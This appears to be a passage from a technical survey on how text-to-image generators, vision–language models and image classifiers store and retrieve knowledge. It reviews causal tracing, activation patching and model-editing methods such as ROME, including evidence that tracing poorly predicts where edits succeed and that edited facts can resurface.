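In the text encoder, by contrast, only the first attention layer at the subject's last token restored the picture, whichever attribute the researchers traced. In GPT-2, Meng and colleagues had found the largest effect in much later feed-forward layers. A layer this close to the input may matter simply because it passes the name on. The result shows that the picture depends on the encoder processing the name correctly, but it is weaker evidence that this layer stores what a Van Gogh looks like.

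Basu, Rezaei and colleagues (2024), in *On Mechanistic Knowledge Localization in Text-to-Image Generative Models*, report that causal tracing failed to pinpoint knowledge in the newer generators SD-XL and DeepFloyd. They intervened on the cross-attention layers instead, and traced styles, objects and facts to a small fraction of the U-Net's layers. This doesn't necessarily contradict the 2023 result, because interventions on cross-attention find where the prompt influences the image. They would miss knowledge in the convolutional and self-attention layers that the earlier method picked out.

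### Which blocks of a diffusion transformer need the name

Many recent generators use a Transformer in place of the U-Net. In *Localizing Knowledge in Diffusion Transformers*, Zarei, Basu and colleagues (2025) studied three of them. PixArt-α has 28 blocks and SANA has 10, and both take in the prompt through cross-attention. FLUX has 57 blocks and processes prompt and image tokens together, using shared attention.

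The researchers first scored how strongly each block used the words they were interested in. For text token $j$ and image token $i$, the score is

$$\text{cont}_{i,j} = \Big\lVert \sum_{h} a^{h}_{i,j}\, v^{h}_{j} W^{h}_{o} \Big\rVert ,$$

where $a^h_{i,j}$ is the weight that head $h$ gives to the text token and $v^h_j W^h_o$ is the vector the head writes for it. The length of the sum measures how much the word adds to that part of the image. They averaged it over all image tokens, and then over many prompts and random starting points. The blocks with the highest scores for "Batman" are the ones where his name has the most influence on the picture.

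To test the ranking, they gave the top blocks a neutral prompt, such as "a character walking through a desert", while all the other blocks still received the original prompt, which named Batman. If the top blocks matter, Batman should disappear from the picture. The dataset covers six kinds of knowledge, though artistic styles account for 87% of its entries.

| Kind of knowledge | Entries | Neutral replacement |
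|---|---|---|
| Artistic styles | 1,108 | "a painting" |
| Sensitive content | 50 | "a person" |
| Animals | 40 | "an animal" |
| Copyrighted characters | 31 | "a character" |
| Celebrities | 30 | "a person" |
| Landmarks | 20 | "a place" |

The high-scoring blocks were concentrated in a narrow part of SANA and more spread out in PixArt-α, where a few blocks still ranked highly for most kinds of knowledge. In FLUX, withholding the names of copyrighted characters from just two blocks noticeably weakened their depiction. The same kind of test removed characters, landmarks and celebrities much more effectively than animals. Zarei and colleagues take this as a sign that knowledge of animals is more widely distributed. Alternatively, a few blocks may be enough to produce a recognisable animal, such as a penguin, so withholding its name from some of them makes little difference.

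Intervening on four blocks of PixArt-α was enough to remove the style of about 80% of artists, but Picasso typically needed six to eight blocks and Van Gogh about twelve. The researchers suggest that abstract, simple styles occupy fewer blocks than detailed ones. That suggestion is based on GPT-4o's judgement of lists of artists, supported by selected pictures, so it is more a hypothesis than a finding.

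The ranking is a useful shortcut but doesn't always find the most important blocks. The researchers also tested every set of six consecutive blocks in PixArt-α. The best set lowered a measure of style similarity from 0.848 to 0.767, while the six top-scoring blocks lowered it only to 0.778. Groups of non-consecutive blocks might lower it further.

The larger difficulty is that withholding a name tests where the model uses the prompt, which may not be where it stores the appearance. The test leaves the blocks' weights unchanged, and a block could pass "Batman" from the prompt to later layers that supply the costume. The text encoder may also contribute. PixArt-α uses T5, a language model trained on text, which could have learned that Batman wears a cape but not what a cape looks like in an image. At least part of the visual knowledge must therefore be in the image network. Stable Diffusion's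 text encoder is harder to rule out as a source because it comes from CLIP, which learned from pairs of images and captions.

### Recognising a person and recalling a fact

A vision–language model that answers "Where was the person in this photo born?" must recognise the person and recall a birthplace that the photo doesn't show. If the question includes the person's name, the model only has to recall the birthplace.

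Language models face a similar problem with questions such as "Who is the mother of the inventor of the transistor?" *Hopping Too Late* (2024) found that the models identify the inventor in lower layers and use the result in upper layers to find the mother. If a model identifies the inventor too late, the remaining layers may no longer contain the information needed for the second step. The paper tested this by back-patching, which means copying a vector from a later layer into an earlier one and letting the model continue from there, and this often produced the right answer.

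#### The same question with a name and with a picture

Cohen, Gottesman and colleagues (2024), in *Performance Gap in Entity Knowledge Extraction Across Modalities in Vision Language Models*, tested whether the same problem affects questions about pictures. They collected 15,395 pictures of celebrities, landmarks, paintings and brand logos, with at least two factual questions about each subject. They asked each model to name the subjects and kept only those it named correctly. They then asked the factual questions twice, once with the subject's name in the text and once with the picture.

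*Too Late to Recall* used a similar filter and 1,000 questions per model, but for most of its 14 models, the answers to questions with names came from the original language model, before it was trained to work with images. Its gaps may therefore partly reflect facts that the model lost during that training. Such losses cannot explain the gaps that Cohen and colleagues found within a single model. The table gives accuracy for some of the models in both studies.

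| Study | Model | With the name | With the picture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 45.3% | 27.6% |
| Cohen and colleagues | LLaVA-1.6-34B | 65.6% | 53.4% |
| Cohen and colleagues | Qwen2-VL | 47.6% | 43.3% |
| *Too Late to Recall* | LLaVA-1.5-7B | 30% | 19% |
| *Too Late to Recall* | LLaVA-1.5-13B | 44% | 28% |
| *Too Late to Recall* | Pixtral-Large-124B | 68% | 56% |
| *Too Late to Recall* | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 30% | 28% |
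| *Too Late to Recall* | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 49% | 53% |
| *Too Late to Recall* | Gemma-3-12B | 40% | 40% |
| *Too Late to Recall* | GPT-4o | 77% | 73% |

Each model answered questions only about subjects it could recognise, so only the two figures within a row are comparable. Eleven of the 14 models in the second study did worse with a picture. The drop was largest in the LLaVA models, which add an image encoder to a finished language model with relatively little further training. It was small or absent in Gemma 3, which was trained on images and text together from the start, and in the Qwen models, which had much more training on images.

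A picture can also make a question easier by giving hints about the answer. For example, a model may guess that an athlete in a French national shirt speaks French. Qwen2-VL answered 44.5% of questions about paintings correctly when given the picture, but only 27.6% when given the title. Such hints raise the scores for pictures, so the loss in recall itself may be larger than the gaps in scores.

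When asked for the spouse or parent of a person in a picture, models often gave the name of the person pictured. They had recognized the person but failed to recall the relative. Since the same models often answered correctly when given the person's name, many of these errors are failures to retrieve a fact that the language model has stored.

Most of the models in the table date from 2023 to early 2025, and the gap can vary between models of the same design. *VISTA-Bench* (2026) compares models' performance on ordinary text and on pictures of text, so they don't need to recognise a face or a building. One model scored 31.0 points lower on pictures, but MiMo-VL-7B-RL scored only 0.3 lower. Ovis2.5-9B lost 1.0 point on perception questions and 15.7 on questions that combine images with knowledge, so a small average loss can include a large loss in recall.

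#### When recognition is complete

To find out when a model finishes using a picture, Cohen and colleagues ran it on two pictures, such as one of LeBron James and one of the Spotify logo. At one layer, they replaced all the image vectors from the first run with those from the second, then asked the model to name the subject.

In LLaVA-1.5-7B, whose language model has 32 layers, the output always named the inserted subject when the swap was made at layer 14 or earlier, and mostly named the original subject when it was made at about layer 20 or later. In two versions of LLaVA-MORE, a related model, the output changed from the inserted subject to the original at about layer 17 or 24, depending on the image encoder. The words that produce the answer therefore depend on image information that reaches them in the middle layers or later, which leaves relatively few layers for recalling a fact.

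This doesn't show that the model needs all those layers to recognise the subject, because the image vectors might identify LeBron James many layers before the later tokens use them. The researchers tested this by freezing the image vectors at an early layer and copying them into every layer up to 20. LLaVA-1.5-7B then no longer recognised many subjects, though it recognised more with each additional layer of processing before the freeze. LLaVA-MORE still recognised nearly half of its subjects with one encoder and over 30% with the other, even when the image vectors went through no layers of the language model before the freeze. For these subjects, the vectors that enter the language model already contain enough information to identify them.

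*Too Late to Recall* used linear probes on the vectors of the question's words to try to identify which of 50 ImageNet classes a picture showed. The probes did poorly until the middle or later layers in three LLaVA-style models, but did well from the start in Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5-VL. Patching gave a matching result. When the original language models processed a name, early layers at the name and later layers at the last token both mattered for recall, as in the staged account of recall. When given a picture, the LLaVA models used only the later site, while Gemma and Qwen used both. However, because the probes read the question's vectors and not the image's, they show when the class reaches the question, which may be well after the image vectors contain it.

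#### Whether it comes too late

If late recognition causes the errors, the gap should be smaller for subjects that a model recognises early. Cohen and colleagues divided the subjects into those LLaVA-MORE could still identify with image vectors frozen before layer 5 and those that needed more processing.

| Image encoder | When recognised | With the name | With the picture | Share of correct answers lost |
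|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | Early | 44.2% | 26.0% | 41% |
| CLIP | Late | 34.7% | 19.2% | 45% |
| SigLIP | Early | 41.7% | 23.4% | 44% |
| SigLIP | Late | 33.8% | 16.8% | 50% |

The gap in percentage points is slightly larger for the subjects recognised early, whereas the explanation predicts a smaller one. The researchers suggest that the identity is available early but reaches the question too late to help. However, the model answers more questions about these subjects correctly when given their names, and as a share of those correct answers, the loss is slightly smaller than for other subjects. The comparison therefore can't show whether the explanation is right.

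Back-patching is a more direct test. *Too Late to Recall* copied image vectors from the middle layers of three LLaVA models into earlier layers, so that the early feed-forward layers could process the subject again. The researchers tested each model on 100 questions that it had answered incorrectly but its original language model had answered correctly. Back-patching corrected only 13% of the answers on average.

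A second intervention did better. The researchers gave the subject's name to the original language model, saved the outputs of its early feed-forward layers at the name, and inserted them into the early layers of the vision–language model. This corrected 35% of the answers, compared with 16% when they inserted the same outputs at a random position. The later layers can therefore use these outputs, which contain part of what LLaVA lacks.

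The result is weaker evidence about timing. The inserted outputs come from a run that included the subject's name, so they supply the subject's identity and perhaps some of the fact. The researchers also chose the position by calculating where the insertion would most favour the language model's output, and that output was correct for every question in the test. About two-thirds of the errors remained after the insertion.

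The image vectors may also be in the wrong form for the early layers. In the LLaVA models, image vectors have an average similarity of only 0.06 to 0.08 to word vectors, on a scale where 1 means the same direction. Feed-forward keys that respond to "LeBron James" in text might not respond to such a vector even if it clearly identified him. Copying middle-layer image vectors into the early layers would not necessarily correct this.

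Asking the model to identify the subject in writing before answering avoids both problems, because the name then passes through every layer as ordinary text. With this prompt, LLaVA-1.5-13B improved from 28% to 37% and Pixtral-12B from 36% to 48%, though LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 19% to 18%. The prompt also asks for background knowledge about the subject, which can help on its own. A similar prompt without a picture improved the language models by one to seven points. Most vision–language models gained more, which fits the view that much of the difficulty is getting from the picture to a usable name.

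### When the picture contradicts what the model knows

A model may retrieve a fact but answer from the picture instead. Lietzow, Bitterman and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Default, Prior-Override*, studied this with Visual-Counterfact, a set of 469 pictures of objects in the wrong colour, such as a blue strawberry. For the same picture, they asked either what colour this strawberry is (the right answer is "blue") or what colour a strawberry usually is ("red").

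The five models tested have 3 to 10 billion parameters. All of them usually named the visible colour correctly, but when the picture contradicted the normal colour, they named the normal colour correctly only 18% to 56% of the time. When the picture showed the normal colour, they answered the same question correctly over 90% of the time. This doesn't prove that the models have stored the normal colour, because they could read it from the picture. The later experiments therefore used only pictures for which a model answered both questions correctly.

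#### Finding the heads that favour stored knowledge

The researchers patched activations between the two questions at the last token. They measured each effect with a restoration score:

$$R = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}}{\Delta_{\text{source}} - \Delta_{\text{target}}} .$$

Here $\Delta$ is the model's score for the usual colour minus its score for the visible one. Suppose $\Delta$ is 6 when the question is about strawberries in general and −4 when it is about the strawberry in the image. If copying one head's output from the first run into the second raises $\Delta$ from −4 to −2, the restoration score is $(-2 + 4)/(6 + 4) = 0.2$, which means the head accounts for a fifth of the difference between the two runs.

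Most heads had scores close to zero. The researchers selected those with scores more than two standard deviations from the average. These made up 2.5% to 4.8% of all heads and were mostly in the second half of the network, and the researchers concluded that the mechanism is sparse. However, the percentage partly reflects the cut-off, since about 4.6% of values in a normal distribution lie that far out. Removing the heads gives better evidence of their importance.

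In each model, between 8 and 24 attention heads promoted the answer the question called for. The researchers zeroed the outputs of all these heads at the last token. Separately, they did the same with any whole feed-forward layers that promoted that answer.

| Model | Right about the usual colour despite the picture | Usual-colour answers changed without the heads | Visible-colour answers changed without the heads | Usual-colour answers changed without the feed-forward layers |
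|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL 3B | 17.7% | 84.9% | 1.4% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL 7B | 55.7% | 68.4% | 2.4% | 28.8% |
| LLaVA-NeXT 7B | 21.7% | 75.0% | 7.5% | None found |
| PaliGemma 3B | 32.4% | 95.9% | 0.8% | None found |
| PaliGemma 10B | 44.6% | 88.7% | 1.7% | None found |

Without these heads, the models mostly answered from the picture, whichever question they received. Lietzow and colleagues conclude that the models do this by default and need a small group of heads to answer from stored knowledge instead. Some of these heads seem to direct the flow of information, and a few late ones write the answer itself. In the Qwen and LLaVA models, many heads shift their attention from the image to the text when the question is about the usual colour. In PaliGemma, they keep attending to the image but take different information from it.

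The contrast between the two answers depends partly on how the researchers looked for the heads. They compared two questions about one picture, which is a good way to find heads that respond to the word "usually". When they kept the same question and changed the picture, they found heads whose removal altered between 1.8% and 40.6% of the visible-colour answers. Answers from the picture are still more robust, but in some models the difference is much smaller than in the table.

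Colour conflicts are very simple, so the researchers repeated the experiment with WHOOPS!, a collection of odd scenes such as a snowplough clearing sand. Only 17 to 33 pictures per model were usable. The search again found most of the same heads, including all 12 in the larger PaliGemma model. Removing the heads found in this search changed 38% to 59% of the answers based on stored knowledge and 4% to 14% of those based on the picture. The difference was statistically significant in four of the five models.

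#### Why feed-forward layers appear to matter less

Only the Qwen models had feed-forward layers that clearly promoted the stored answer, and removing these layers from the 7B version had less than half the effect of removing the heads. Lietzow and colleagues suggest that the layers strengthen stored knowledge after the heads have selected it.

This is compatible with feed-forward layers storing the colour of strawberries. All the interventions were at the last token, so they would miss an early layer that retrieves "red" while processing the word "strawberry". Dai and colleagues' scores at BERT's blank have the same limitation. The researchers say their conclusions concern only the late choice between answers.

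### Changing one detail of the picture

In *V-SEAM*, Wang, Hu and Jiang (2025) kept the question fixed and edited specific parts of the image, whereas earlier studies had often covered the whole image with noise, which damages everything in it. For a question such as "Is the object red?", they used an image editor to change only the object's colour. In other images they replaced an object or altered the relation between two objects. They used 12,647 yes-or-no questions and two models, LLaVA-1.5 and InstructBLIP, and kept only the cases in which the edit turned a correct answer into a wrong one. They then restored activations from the original image to see which ones brought back the correct answer.

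Restoring image vectors helped mainly in the early layers, and restoring the question's vectors helped mainly in the later ones, after a middle stage in which the model combines the two. The model assembled information about objects earlier than information about attributes and relations. At the last token, attention had its strongest effect at layer 16 in LLaVA and layer 13 in InstructBLIP, and feed-forward layers had theirs at layers 18 and 23, respectively. When the researchers translated the layers' outputs into words, attention tended to produce clues such as "ski" or "woman", and feed-forward layers produced "yes" or "no".

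Attention therefore appears to gather the relevant evidence before the feed-forward layers determine the answer. In the strawberry experiments, attention heads also determined which information influenced the answer. But the late feed-forward layers matter more here, perhaps because answering a yes-or-no question requires the model to compare the evidence with the question's wording, whereas in the strawberry experiments the colour itself, "red" or "blue", was the answer.

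Wang and colleagues also scored each head by replacing its output with the average output of the other heads in its layer. Removing the ten most helpful heads lowered LLaVA's average accuracy from 84.7% to 82.3%, and removing the ten most harmful ones raised it to 88.5%. Accuracy was 84.6% after removing ten random heads. Helpful heads tended to differ between objects, attributes and relations, while several harmful heads in the last few layers of LLaVA affected all three.

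These experiments control the picture better than those that use noise, but they are less informative about stored facts, because the colour that determines the answer is visible in the image.

### What belongs to the image encoder

All four studies of vision–language models patched the language model or the vectors entering it, so the layers they identify are layers of the language model. In the strawberry experiment, the image encoder may have contributed no stored knowledge about the usual colour, because the question contains the word "strawberry" and the language model could have learned the colour from text. Similarly, when LLaVA correctly states someone's birthplace from a name but not from a photo, the correct answer shows that the language model can supply the birthplace without the encoder.

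The encoder's contribution is clearer in recognition. LLaVA-MORE could identify many subjects from image vectors that the language model had not yet processed, so the encoder and the layers connecting it to the language model must distinguish one celebrity or landmark from another. This requires stored visual knowledge, but not necessarily stored names. The encoder might produce a distinctive vector for LeBron James's face, and the language model might then supply his name. CLIP and SigLIP learn from captions, which often name people and places, so they may also store part of the link between appearance and name.

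Cohen and colleagues came closest to testing the encoder when they compared two versions of LLaVA-MORE that use the same language model. In their table of results, the version with CLIP recognised 844 subjects and the version with SigLIP recognised 660, although they write that SigLIP recognised more. The gap between names and pictures was similar, at 16 and 18 points. We would expect this if the encoder mainly affects which subjects a model can recognise, and the loss after recognition arises in the language model. But the developers trained the two versions separately, and each answered questions about a different set of subjects. Swapping the encoder's activations for two faces would test more directly where it distinguishes them, and whether its layers contain anything about a person beyond their appearance.

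## Editing a model as a test of where its knowledge is

If a fact is stored in a particular layer, changing that layer's weights should change the model's answer. The reverse inference, from a successful edit to where the fact was stored, is weaker because the same edit might have worked in another layer. Researchers often make this inference when they edit the layer that an earlier experiment pointed to and see the answer change. Testing it requires editing many layers, including some where tracing found little.

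Researchers usually judge an edit by its reliability, generalisation and locality. Suppose someone edits a language model so that it places the Space Needle in Paris. Reliability means that the model gives the new answer to the prompt used for the edit. Generalisation means that it also gives that answer to reworded versions of the prompt, and locality means that it still places other Seattle landmarks in Seattle. For an image classifier, the tests use similar photographs instead of reworded prompts, and unrelated photographs instead of prompts about other landmarks.

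### Writing one fact into one layer

After tracing facts in GPT-2 XL, Meng and colleagues developed Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), which changes a fact by rewriting the second matrix of one feed-forward layer. They treat this matrix, $W$, as a single linear memory. The key $k$ is the whole pattern of neuron activations, rather than one neuron's input weights, and the value is the layer's output, $v = Wk$. An edit has three steps:

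1. Run the model on 50 short random texts that each end with "Space Needle", and average the neurons' activations at the last token of the name. This gives the key $k_*$.
2. Search for an output vector $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris". A penalty keeps its continuations of "Space Needle is a" close to the original ones, so that it doesn't forget what kind of thing the Space Needle is.
3. Change the matrix so that $k_*$ produces $v_*$.

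The third step has an exact solution:

$$\hat{W} = W + \Lambda\,(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top}, \qquad \Lambda = \frac{v_* - W k_*}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*} .$$

The matrix $C$, estimated from Wikipedia text, describes which directions are common among the layer's other keys. For any key $k$, the edit changes the output by

$$(v_* - W k_*)\,\frac{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k}{(C^{-1}k_*)^{\top} k_*} .$$

The fraction is 1 when $k$ is the Space Needle's key, so the edited layer outputs exactly $v_*$ for that key. The effect on other keys depends on how much they overlap with it. If $C$ is the identity matrix and $k_* = (1, 0)$, the output for the key $(0, 1)$ doesn't change, but the output for $(0.5, 1)$ changes by half as much as the output for $k_*$. In a real layer, multiplying by $C^{-1}$ makes the edit depend less on directions that many other keys share.

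On 10,000 facts from a standard question set, the model edited with ROME gave the intended answer 99.8% of the time, compared with 22.2% before editing. Ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer reached 99.6%, so this measure barely distinguishes the methods. Meng and colleagues put more weight on CounterFact, a harder set of false statements, where ROME achieved both generalisation and locality while the other methods lacked one or the other. They took this to confirm that feed-forward layers in the middle of the network store facts.

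But the formula makes $k_*$ produce $v_*$ in any matrix, even one with random weights. The second step succeeds wherever the layer's output has enough influence on the answer. A successful edit therefore shows that the layer can control the model's answer about where the Space Needle is, which would be true of many layers that never held the original fact.

### Comparing tracing with editing, fact by fact

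Meng and colleagues had compared tracing and editing using averages over many facts. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, compared them for each fact separately. They took 652 CounterFact facts that GPT-J, a 28-layer language model, completed correctly. For each fact they measured how much of the lost probability causal tracing restored at a layer. They then edited that layer with ROME and calculated a rewrite score:

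$$\frac{p_{\text{edited}}(\text{new answer}) - p_{\text{original}}(\text{new answer})}{1 - p_{\text{original}}(\text{new answer})} .$$

A score of 1 means the edit raised the new answer's probability as far as possible. The experiment was repeated at nine layers, from the bottom of the network to the top.

Edits generally did not score higher at layers with strong tracing effects, as they should if tracing shows where to edit. The correlation between tracing effect and edit score was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in scores, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. Editing the layers that ROME and its successor MEMIT normally use still changed many facts that tracing placed elsewhere, for example in layers 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

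These percentages are hard to interpret because ROME's average score was above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the apparent importance of the choice of layer may come from failures at the last one. But the high scores also weaken the inference from successful editing to where a fact is stored, since they show that editing works at almost any layer. Hase and colleagues also got similar results with measures of generalisation and locality, with a second model and dataset, and when they located facts by zeroing activations instead of restoring them.

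Inserting a false fact may be the wrong kind of edit to compare with tracing, so the researchers tried four other tasks, using prompts such as "Autonomous University of Madrid, which is located in". In three of them, they erased the answer "Spain", strengthened it, or replaced it with whatever the model had said when noise obscured the university's name. In the fourth, which closely imitates causal tracing, they trained the model to say "Spain" despite the noise. Across all the tasks and four editing methods, tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation. The relationship was clearest in the task that imitated tracing, but even there, always editing an early-to-middle layer worked better than using the tracing result to choose a layer.

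Hase and colleagues' explanation is that tracing finds where information about a fact appears in the activations, while editing finds where a change can alter the answer. Because each layer adds to the residual stream, an edit in one layer may override what five or ten others contributed. Perhaps many layers could store a given fact, and only some happen to do so. They find this possibility puzzling, because swapping a Transformer's layers usually damages the model badly. Redundant routes to the same answer, such as those Hochman and colleagues later found, could also make the best place to edit differ from the place with the largest tracing effect.

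#### Agreement about the token

Tracing is better at predicting which token to edit. On average, ROME works best at the last token of the subject, where tracing also finds the strongest effect from feed-forward layers. Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, found the same agreement in models that fill in blanks throughout a text over several steps instead of writing from left to right. The best layers for editing overlapped with the traced layers but did not match them exactly, so Park and Jo chose the layers by trying them.

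Their edits worked for one-token answers but failed increasingly often for longer ones. The cause was how they optimised the edits, not the location. They optimised each edit with the whole answer blank, but the model fills in a long answer piece by piece, so it also has to work from partly completed answers. Including these in the optimisation restored much of the lost performance at the same location. A failed edit is therefore poor evidence that a fact is stored elsewhere.

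#### Edits in random places

Wang and Veitch (2025), in *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, added a control that many editing studies lack. They studied truthfulness in Alpaca-7B, a language model with 1,024 attention heads, and used linear probes to find the 16 heads whose activations best separated true answers from false ones. Adding a simple "truthful" direction to these heads improved the model's answers, while doing the same to 16 random heads usually had no noticeable effect. By the usual standard, this would be strong evidence that truthfulness is localized in the selected heads.

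When the researchers trained the best possible edit for each set of heads, edits to random heads worked about as well as edits to the selected ones, and both came close to an edit of all the heads. They also tried 24 random heads one at a time and found five that did as well, none of which had a high probe score. The selected heads' original advantage probably arose because the researchers had used the same activations to choose the heads and calculate the edit.

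Truthfulness is a general tendency rather than a single fact, so the result may not fully apply to editing a fact about the Space Needle. The selected heads also kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions. Still, ROME's second step is a similar kind of optimisation, and a strong optimiser can make many parts of a model look important.

### Old answers that return

If an edit replaced the stored fact, the old answer should not come back. *Revealing the Deceptiveness of Knowledge Editing* (Xie, Cao and colleagues, 2025) calls an edit superficial when the model gives the new answer to an ordinary prompt but returns to the old one when certain text is placed before the prompt. In one example, an edit changes the model's answer for who is president of the United States from Joe Biden to Donald Trump. The edited model gives the new answer to the ordinary prompt, but returns to Joe Biden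 when the prompt begins with "Is Joe Biden the President of the U.S.?"

They tested seven editing methods using three kinds of introduction: a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a repetition of it, or a question that contained it. For five of these methods, the table shows how often the edited LLaMA3-8B-Instruct returned to the old answer.

| Editing method | After a summary | After repetition | After a question |
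|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 49.5% | 30.7% | 29.1% |
| ROME | 55.0% | 61.7% | 38.4% |
| MEMIT | 52.8% | 40.2% | 37.2% |
| PMET | 70.3% | 66.7% | 39.3% |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5% | 68.2% | 34.5% |

All five methods changed the answer to the direct prompt in at least 94% of cases. PMET and AlphaEdit scored best on locality, but when the introduction was a summary or a repetition, the old answer returned more often after their edits than after those of the other three methods. This may be partly because an edit confined to a narrow set of inputs leaves more of the original model intact.

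Patching experiments suggested two causes. The introduction made the early layers build up the new answer less strongly at the subject's last token, although the new answer still ranked above the old one there. Attention heads in later layers then added the old answer at the end of the prompt, which Xie and colleagues traced to particular directions in the heads' output matrices. If these heads hold part of the original fact, an edit to a feed-forward layer would leave that part in place. Storage in these heads would fit Geva and colleagues' evidence that some attention heads map a subject directly to an attribute.

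However, every introduction in the test contains the old answer, so the heads could be copying "Joe Biden" from the prompt instead of retrieving the name from the weights. An introduction that cued the old fact without naming the answer would distinguish between the two. The researchers also built the test set from cases that met their definition of superficial editing, so the percentages probably exaggerate how often an ordinary edit would fail. The results still show that an edit can score high on reliability and generalisation even when the old answer is easy to recover.

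### Rewriting the rules of an image classifier

The rank-one edit came to language models from research on images. In 2020, Bau and colleagues used one to make an image generator draw trees instead of domes. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues, 2021) applied the method to convolutional classifiers, whose layers use the same small filters at every position in an image.

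One of their aims was to make a classifier recognise vehicles on snowy roads. They took a single picture of a police van and made a second version with the road replaced by snow. From the road's position in each version, they used the snowy version's activations just before a chosen layer as keys, and the original's activations just after that layer as values. They then changed the layer so that it produced the same output for snow as it had for road.

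The edit reduced errors on real photographs of several kinds of vehicle, although the only example was an altered picture of a police van. Fine-tuning on the same example did not help. On 246 test images that contained snow, accuracy fell from 92.27% to 91.05%, a difference of three images. In a second experiment, an edit corrected a known weakness of CLIP, which tended to classify household objects as iPods if they had a piece of paper with the word "iPod" attached. Mapping the written word to a blank area in one example image removed all these errors.

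These results show that a layer can represent snow as a separate component and that changing the layer's response to snow affects many classes at once. They are weaker evidence of where the classifier stores its knowledge of snow or roads. In a larger set of tests, Santurkar and colleagues chose which layer to edit by performance on validation images, without testing a hypothesis about where the knowledge is. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) reports that editing different layers of another convolutional classifier, ResNet-18, gives very different results. It proposes choosing the layer by estimating where an edit would reduce the error fastest, which again measures how useful a layer is for correction.

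### Feed-forward layers in a vision transformer

Yang, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Where to Edit Vision Transformers*, compared edits at different locations in a model. They used 100 photographs of volleyball that a ViT-B/16 had classified as basketball. For each photograph, they fine-tuned part of the model until it gave the right label, then measured generalisation and locality. They tried ten groups of three neighbouring layers, from layers 1–3 to layers 10–12, and changed either the feed-forward or the attention parts.

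Fine-tuning the feed-forward parts of layers 8 to 10 gave the best balance. Fine-tuning attention harmed the model's other predictions more. The researchers used layers 8 to 10 in all their later experiments, but they chose these layers by testing only one kind of mistake. They might have chosen other layers if they had tested oil paintings or confusions between animals.

#### Learning which weights to change

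Even three feed-forward layers contain millions of weights. Yang and colleagues therefore trained a second network to choose a subset for each image. It produces a mask $\bar{m}$ of zeros and ones, which limits the change $\Delta\phi$ to the model's original weights $\phi$:

$$\phi^{\star} = \phi + \bar{m} \odot \Delta\phi .$$

The symbol $\odot$ means that the mask multiplies each weight's change separately. In practice, the mask has one setting for each neuron in each of the six matrices. In the key–value reading, it can therefore allow a change to a neuron's key, its value, both or neither.

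Real mistakes with correct labels are expensive to collect, so the researchers trained the mask-making network on artificial ones. They pasted a patch from an unrelated picture onto a photograph, which changed the classifier's probabilities. They then fine-tuned only the weights allowed by the mask, to restore the original probabilities. The mask-making network learned from how well this fine-tuning restored them, with a penalty for choosing many weights. At test time, the network receives a real mistake and selects the weights, which ordinary fine-tuning then updates.

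The test set contained 2,354 natural photographs in 16 groups, such as volleyball mistaken for basketball, 860 generated oil paintings, and 1,092 generated images with stage lighting. To make the test of locality difficult, the researchers used 2,071 other images that the model could only just classify, because a small disturbance to the model is most likely to change its predictions on those.

Nearly every editing method corrected the image it was given, but the methods differed in their effects on other images. The learned mask gave the best combinations of generalisation and locality in both ViTs tested. Sparser masks improved locality but reduced generalisation. Depending on the setting, the edits changed between 0.83% and 12.4% of the model's weights.

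#### How much the mask says about location

The study's comparison with random masks is its most useful evidence about where knowledge is stored. Random masks of the same size as the learned ones did about as well as fine-tuning with a penalty that favours few changes, but they did significantly worse than the learned masks when the edit was limited to less than 1.65% of the weights. The exact choice of neurons therefore matters most when few are edited, while a larger edit can succeed with a fairly arbitrary set. This resembles the result of Wang and Veitch, although here a learned location did beat random ones under the tightest limit.

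The learned masks also overlapped much more for images with the same kind of mistake than for images with different kinds. This suggests that the masks reflect something specific about each mistake, but the published comparison covers only six images from three groups. It also doesn't show whether the masks reflect stored knowledge of volleyball or visual features that these photographs share.

ROME did poorly in this benchmark, but the comparison was not a fair test of rank-one editing. Yang and colleagues applied ROME to the last feed-forward layer and two other methods to the last three, but applied their own method and plain fine-tuning to layers 8 to 10. ROME might have done better a few layers earlier, because the last feed-forward layer updates the patches too late to affect the label.

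### Attention heads as the place to edit

In *Model Editing for Vision Transformers*, Huang, Zhao and Huang (2025) argue that earlier work was wrong to copy its focus on feed-forward layers from language models. They report that attention influences a ViT's predictions more than the feed-forward layers do. Their method finds the attention heads most responsible for a wrong prediction, removes the corresponding features, and then learns a projection matrix that adjusts the image representation so that predictions for unrelated images stay stable. They report better generalisation and locality than existing methods for editing ViTs.

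Removing an attention head can also correct an error. In *How Does Attention Work in Vision Transformers?* (2023), a ViT misclassified a picture of an overskirt, and switching off one head in the last layer sharply raised the probability of the right label. For another picture, one head in that layer mostly supported "sunglass" and another supported "jersey", so removing the first lowered the probability of "sunglass" and removing the second raised it. These results come from single images chosen as illustrations. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) reduces or removes the output of vulnerable heads so that written words in a picture mislead a ViT less. Santurkar and colleagues had earlier corrected the same weakness in a convolutional model by rewriting one layer.

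In all these cases, the heads may only be passing on what feed-forward layers wrote into the patches, as some do in CLIP. Removing a head's output would then correct the label without changing the stored knowledge behind the mistake.

### Whether the two vision results conflict

Yang and colleagues' results seem to favour feed-forward layers, while Huang and colleagues' seem to favour attention. *APLA* (2025) also points to attention. It reports that the best way to adapt a ViT to a new task is to tune only the matrix that combines the outputs of the attention heads, which worked better than tuning the whole model. However, the three studies used different criteria and made different changes.

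| Study | What it looked for | What it changed | Place it favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | Correcting similar images with little harm to others | Weights, by fine-tuning on one image | Feed-forward layers 8 to 10 |
| Huang and colleagues | The strongest influence on the prediction | Features from selected heads, plus a projection | Attention heads |
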